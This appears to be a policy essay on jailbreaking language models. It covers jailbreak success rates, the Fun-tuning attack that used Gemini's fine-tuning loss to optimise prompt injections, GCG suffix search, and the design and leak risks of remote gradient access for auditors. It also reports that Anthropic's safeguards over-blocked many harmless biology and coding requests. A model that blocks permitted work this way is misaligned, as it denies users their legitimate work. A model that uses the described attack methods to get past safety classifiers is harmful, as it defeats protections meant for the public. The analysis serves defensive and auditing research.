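The leaderboard's July tests predate Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2. For some newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical or biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later, it is 5.7% and 6.2%.

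If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success in biology after about 24 attempts on Astra and 11 on Neon. These figures are rough because real attempts vary in quality and requests vary in difficulty. One success is also much less than a method that works on 75% of a domain's requests. The gap between OpenAI's and Google's models fits the July pattern but looks much smaller on this measure.

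Gray Swan ran a public competition with 24 models from November 16 to 27. Attempts to break the models succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%).

A provider can also change the safeguards on a model that is already on sale. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because so many of the blocked requests were harmless. It still blocks requests in areas such as virology and toxicology, which make up much of what the leaderboard covered. But the leaderboard tested the stricter version, so its biology result may no longer hold.

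### The trail an attacker leaves

The low dollar costs depend on the provider letting the attacker continue. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated black-box attack had broken commercial safety classifiers for hundreds of dollars, using 660,000 to 800,000 queries from accounts that, unlike an ordinary attacker's, were exempt from bans.

Participants in Anthropic's program needed about 114,000 queries per high-risk jailbreak of the two-stage system. If the classifiers flagged nearly all of these and the provider closed each account after 100 flagged requests, an attacker would need more than 1,000 accounts, and would have to pay for each in a way the provider couldn't link to the others.

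Such a rule wouldn't affect most honest users. At a flag rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 requests would get 0.5 flags on average. But a biologist or a security engineer might get dozens doing ordinary work, especially on a model like Fable 5 that deliberately blocks many harmless requests. To keep these customers, a provider has to tolerate more flags or look at what the flagged requests have in common, and either approach lets attackers make more attempts.

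Providers can also learn from flagged requests afterward. Anthropic lists the analysis of past misuse among Fable 5's defenses, and OpenAI's November 2026 *Managing frontier AI risk* includes monitoring alongside safeguards that block requests. Once a provider knows about a jailbreak, it can train against it. Less than three weeks after the export controls, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. An attacker who spends weeks on a black-box search may therefore have only a short time to use the result.

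Detection helps much less when the safeguards are weak. About one in 16 random combinations was universal on Grok 4.5. Trying 16 combinations on eight requests in each of five domains takes 640 queries, plus a few hundred to confirm the best ones. Many of the attacker's requests would also succeed during this search, and a request that no safeguard catches may not be flagged.

An attacker who runs GCG on their own copy of a model can search without a provider counting the failures or closing their account. For a closed model, that copy has to be a surrogate, and suffixes from surrogates seldom work on well-defended models from other families. The search also can't account for the provider's classifier, because the attacker has no copy of it. The provider sees nothing until the attacker tests the finished suffixes, which may take only a handful of requests.

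## Giving outside researchers gradients without the weights

A developer can run GCG on its own closed model, but outsiders then have to trust the developer's account of the results, since suffixes from a surrogate model are a poor test of robustness. The developer could instead keep the weights on its servers and let approved researchers compute gradients through a remote service.

### The case for remote gradients

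Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access. They say it would let researchers run gradient attacks, alter activations and fine-tune the model, but not copy the parameters as they could with full white-box access. Researchers with black-box access are limited to test sets, handwritten attacks, gradient-free search and attacks transferred from other models.

Casper and colleagues argue that many black-box attacks are inefficient versions of white-box ones, because the attacker works through a surrogate or estimates gradients from many queries. Later results only partly support this. On Tulu 3, the white-box attack GCG needed seven times as much computation as the black-box attack PAIR to succeed on half of the requests. Casper and colleagues also count transferred suffixes among the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, but the 2023 suffixes worked on only 2.1% of requests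 to Claude 2.

Their argument about coverage is stronger. They accept that some gradient-free attacks are competitive on language models but point out that gradient search finds unintelligible strings that a person or a rewriting model would almost never produce. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' compute study, for example, extra safety training made a small Qwen3 model harder to jailbreak with PAIR but easier with GCG. An outside tester who had only PAIR would have reported that the training helped.

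Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access to models researchers need. They concluded that robustness research depends on fine-tuning and gradients, though only seven of the papers were about robustness. Yet the research service they recommend would offer token probabilities, fine-tuning and stable access to older models, but not gradients or the model's other internals. They considered internals too sensitive to share while the methods that use them were still immature.

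However, they define gradients as slopes of the loss with respect to the model's weights, while a suffix search needs slopes with respect to the input. For the smallest Llama 2, a full set of weight slopes has about 7 billion numbers, compared with 81,920 for the slopes of a 20-token suffix. A service built only for suffix attacks could therefore return much less data than the one they decided against.

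More recent proposals reserve gradients for special cases. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access and include gradients only in the highest, which they would use for models with a step change in capabilities, for evaluations that decide whether a model is released, or where privacy tools make deep access safe. They match this level to the code's most ambitious standard, "more innovative" processes, and match black-box access to "best practice", so on their reading a developer could follow best practice without offering gradients. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that deeper access will matter more as black-box testing reaches its limits, but notes that it still depends on the developer's discretion.

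### What a gradient service could leak

Charnock and colleagues warn that gradients and activations could help someone reconstruct a model's weights even if the weights stay on a server. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would be fairly safe, but that sharing the products of weights and activations might not be.

GCG shows how a leak could happen. At each position in the suffix, it ranks every token in the vocabulary by a slope:

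slope for a token = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + g_d e_d

Here e₁ to e_d are the numbers in the token's embedding, and g₁ to g_d are the slopes of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens but a d of only 4,096, so each list of 32,000 slopes is a combination of the same 4,096 patterns. Someone who collects more than 4,096 lists will find that the new ones are combinations of the old ones. This reveals d, an architectural detail that developers often keep secret. One full GCG run produces 10,000 lists, from 500 steps at 20 positions.

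GCG uses the gradient only to pick the 256 highest-ranked tokens at each position, so the service could return those tokens without the gradient values. It could also run the whole search itself and return the finished suffix. Casper and colleagues describe a more general design in which researchers write and debug their code on a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one. They also want a way to settle disputes when a developer objects to a request.

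Stolen credentials are another risk. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, consider threats ranging from an access key posted online by mistake to state espionage. Developers can limit the damage with accounts that expire, permissions restricted to the task, and records of every operation. Bucknall and Trager would give the most sensitive access only to the most trusted researchers and have a board independent of the company's own research decide who qualifies.

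*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), based on consultations with 39 experts in a project supported by Google, treats jailbreaks as a separate risk from model theft. The distinction matters for one common reply to the security objections. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors may be less likely than employees to pass trade secrets to competitors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. This is a fair point about trade secrets, but it is less reassuring about jailbreaks because finding them is the auditor's job.

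### What each interface makes possible

The table shows what an attacker can do with each kind of signal. From the second row down, the attacker also sees the model's replies. Suffixes prepared on a surrogate can be tried on any interface that accepts text.

| What the interface returns or accepts | Attacks it makes possible | What the attacker ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a request was blocked | Trial and error against the filter | Text |
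| The reply | Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and trained attacker models | Text |
| Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Random search for a suffix that makes an agreeable first word more likely | Text |
| Training loss on examples the user supplies | Random search aimed at a whole target reply | Text |
| Gradients for the input tokens | GCG and its successors | Text |
| Raw vectors as input | Random noise or, with gradients, optimized vectors | Vectors |

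The last column matters most for security. Someone who finds a suffix through a research service can paste it into the public interface of the same model. The suffix doesn't have to transfer to a different model, which suffixes found on surrogates usually fail to do. It may still fail if the public software splits the text into different tokens, adds different instructions before the conversation, or passes the request through a classifier that the research service left out.

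An optimized vector works only in software that accepts vectors as input, and public chat interfaces accept only text and sometimes images or sound. The attacker can't reliably convert the vector into text, since rounding it to the nearest tokens may give back the original request. A leaked vector is therefore of little use to anyone without access to the research service or a copy of the model.

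A cautious developer could start with a service that accepts vectors and returns gradients only for those vectors. If the developer also kept the token embeddings secret, researchers couldn't use the gradients to rank tokens, since the formula above requires both. The service would also have to limit what it reports about text, because an exact loss is enough to run a random search for jailbreaks.

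Vector attacks are a poor guide to public risk because they can break a model that no known prompt would. The safest service to offer would therefore give researchers the least useful results.

### A fine-tuning service that revealed the loss

Commercial interfaces have already given outsiders enough information to optimize prompts. Many providers let customers fine-tune closed models on their own examples, and they report the training loss so that customers can see whether training is working. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used the training loss reported for Google's Gemini models to search for prompt injections.

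They submitted candidate prompts as training examples, each paired with the reply they wanted, and chose settings under which training barely changed the model. The reported loss then showed roughly how likely the original model was to give that reply. The service shuffled the losses, but the team worked out the order well enough to identify the best candidates. For short replies the loss was noisy, but using it to choose a candidate still worked better than choosing at random.

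The search used no gradients. It placed 20 free tokens on each side of a handwritten injection and tested 1,000 random swaps at a time. After each of 45 rounds, the team tried the current prompt on the ordinary interface, and they kept the prompt that had worked most often. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random numbers in place of the losses.

The table gives success rates in percent on 40 injections, as judged by GPT-4o. The first two rows are for the models the team ran the search on, and the others are for prompts found on one Gemini model and tested on another.

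| Search run on | Tested on | Handwritten injection | Random numbers | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 1.0 Pro | 42.5 | 61.3 | 82.0 |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Flash | 27.5 | 43.8 | 65.3 |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5 | 45.0 | 56.0 |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 39.5 | 71.5 | 72.0 |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5 | 55.5 | 60.5 |
| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0 | 85.5 | 89.0 |

Nearly half of the improvement over the handwritten injections came from adding random tokens and keeping the best of many attempts. Using the loss added another 21 percentage points on each model, or about eight injections out of 40. The sample is small, but the results for the two models agree.

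Labunets and colleagues emphasize how well their prompts worked on other Gemini models, but random tokens transferred almost as well. For prompts developed on 1.5 Flash, the advantage from using the loss fell to between 0.5 and 5 points on other models. Much of the benefit of using the loss seems specific to the model that supplied it, which is a reason to expect access to the target model to help more than access to a related one.

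Each injection took 90 fine-tuning jobs and about 90,000 loss values, roughly a third as many as a full GCG run. Google didn't charge for the jobs at the time, and all the attacks together cost less than $10. But each injection took about 15 hours on 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash. Running 40 injections one after another on 1.5 Flash would take 100 days, although an attacker could run several at once.

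Labunets and colleagues reported the attack to Google in November 2024. By early April 2025, Google had restricted the fine-tuning settings so that customers could no longer match losses to individual inputs or train with such tiny changes. The team objects that such limits also take useful control away from honest customers. They also found that some other providers' settings did not rule out a similar attack.

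The study tested prompt injections against models that are now old, so its success rates are weak evidence about jailbreaks of current models. It is better evidence about how to classify interfaces. Bucknall and Trager recommended offering fine-tuning while withholding gradients, and Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning on custom data one level below gradients, yet a fine-tuning service was enough to optimize an attack. Developers weighing the risk of a gradient service should therefore compare it with what their existing interfaces already reveal.

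### Which safeguards would help

Query caps would restrict honest researchers more than a thief. A full GCG run on one request takes 256,000 loss evaluations, so measuring a success rate on 100 requests takes 25.6 million, while a thief may need only one good suffix. A cap of one million evaluations would prevent a full universal run on 25 requests, which can take 6.4 million, but would still allow three suffixes, each tailored to one request. Charnock and colleagues note that rate limits can keep evaluators from getting statistically significant results.

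Short deadlines have a similar effect. By the earlier estimate, GCG would need more than five days on one GPU to attack an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 requests. The EU code calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. A developer that offered gradients for a week would also have to supply many GPUs.

**Logging** lets the provider of a public interface look for accounts that send many harmful requests. On a research service, every account sends many, so the provider can't easily tell from the requests who intends to misuse the results. But it can keep every suffix the service tests, block those strings on the public interface and trace any that turn up there. Someone could evade an exact match by altering the suffix, though the change might also stop it from working.

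Logs can also protect researchers. Tlaie and Farrell recommend tamper-evident records and digital signatures that confirm which model the evaluators tested. Without them, a developer could give evaluators a more robust version than the one it sells.

**Secure facilities** protect weights much better than they protect suffixes. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model is 140 gigabytes, so limits on outgoing data make it hard to steal unnoticed, but a 20-token suffix can be copied onto a scrap of paper. Casper and colleagues cite International Atomic Energy Agency inspections of nuclear sites as a precedent for on-site work. Tlaie and Farrell also prefer on-site evaluation, but because states may fear espionage, they consider it unworkable as a general requirement until governments agree on an authority to oversee it. They suggest voluntary visits in the meantime.

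Secure hardware could offer some of the same protection remotely by shielding a computation from the people who run the machine. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered this the most promising technical option, but they did not know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. They thought computing on encrypted data was far from ready for modern language models.

**Delayed publication** gives the developer time to respond. Google took about four and a half months to restrict its fine-tuning service, and publishing the method before then would have left it exposed. A delay is less useful for a single suffix, since blocking one string doesn't stop GCG from finding another. Delays also let the developer bury an embarrassing result, unless the two sides agree on a deadline beforehand. Tlaie and Farrell add that confidentiality agreements should not weaken whistleblower protections.

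**Testing suffixes against the deployed classifiers** would show how often the attacks work on the public system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing partly because its results reflect how a system behaves in practice. A gradient attack on the model alone doesn't show this, but researchers can also send each finished suffix through the public system. Suppose suffixes succeed on 60 of 100 requests without the classifiers and on 3 with them. The model's own refusals are then weak, and the classifiers stop most of the attacks that get past them.

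The three successes would still understate the risk, because the search was not optimized against the classifiers. A proper adaptive attack would lower the model's loss and the classifiers' scores together. Gradient search can be very effective against a classifier, as the attacks on OpenAI's open safety classifier showed. Researchers who ran such an attack would obtain suffixes that work on the complete public system, so this is the test where a developer has the most reason to run the search on its own servers and report only the success rate.
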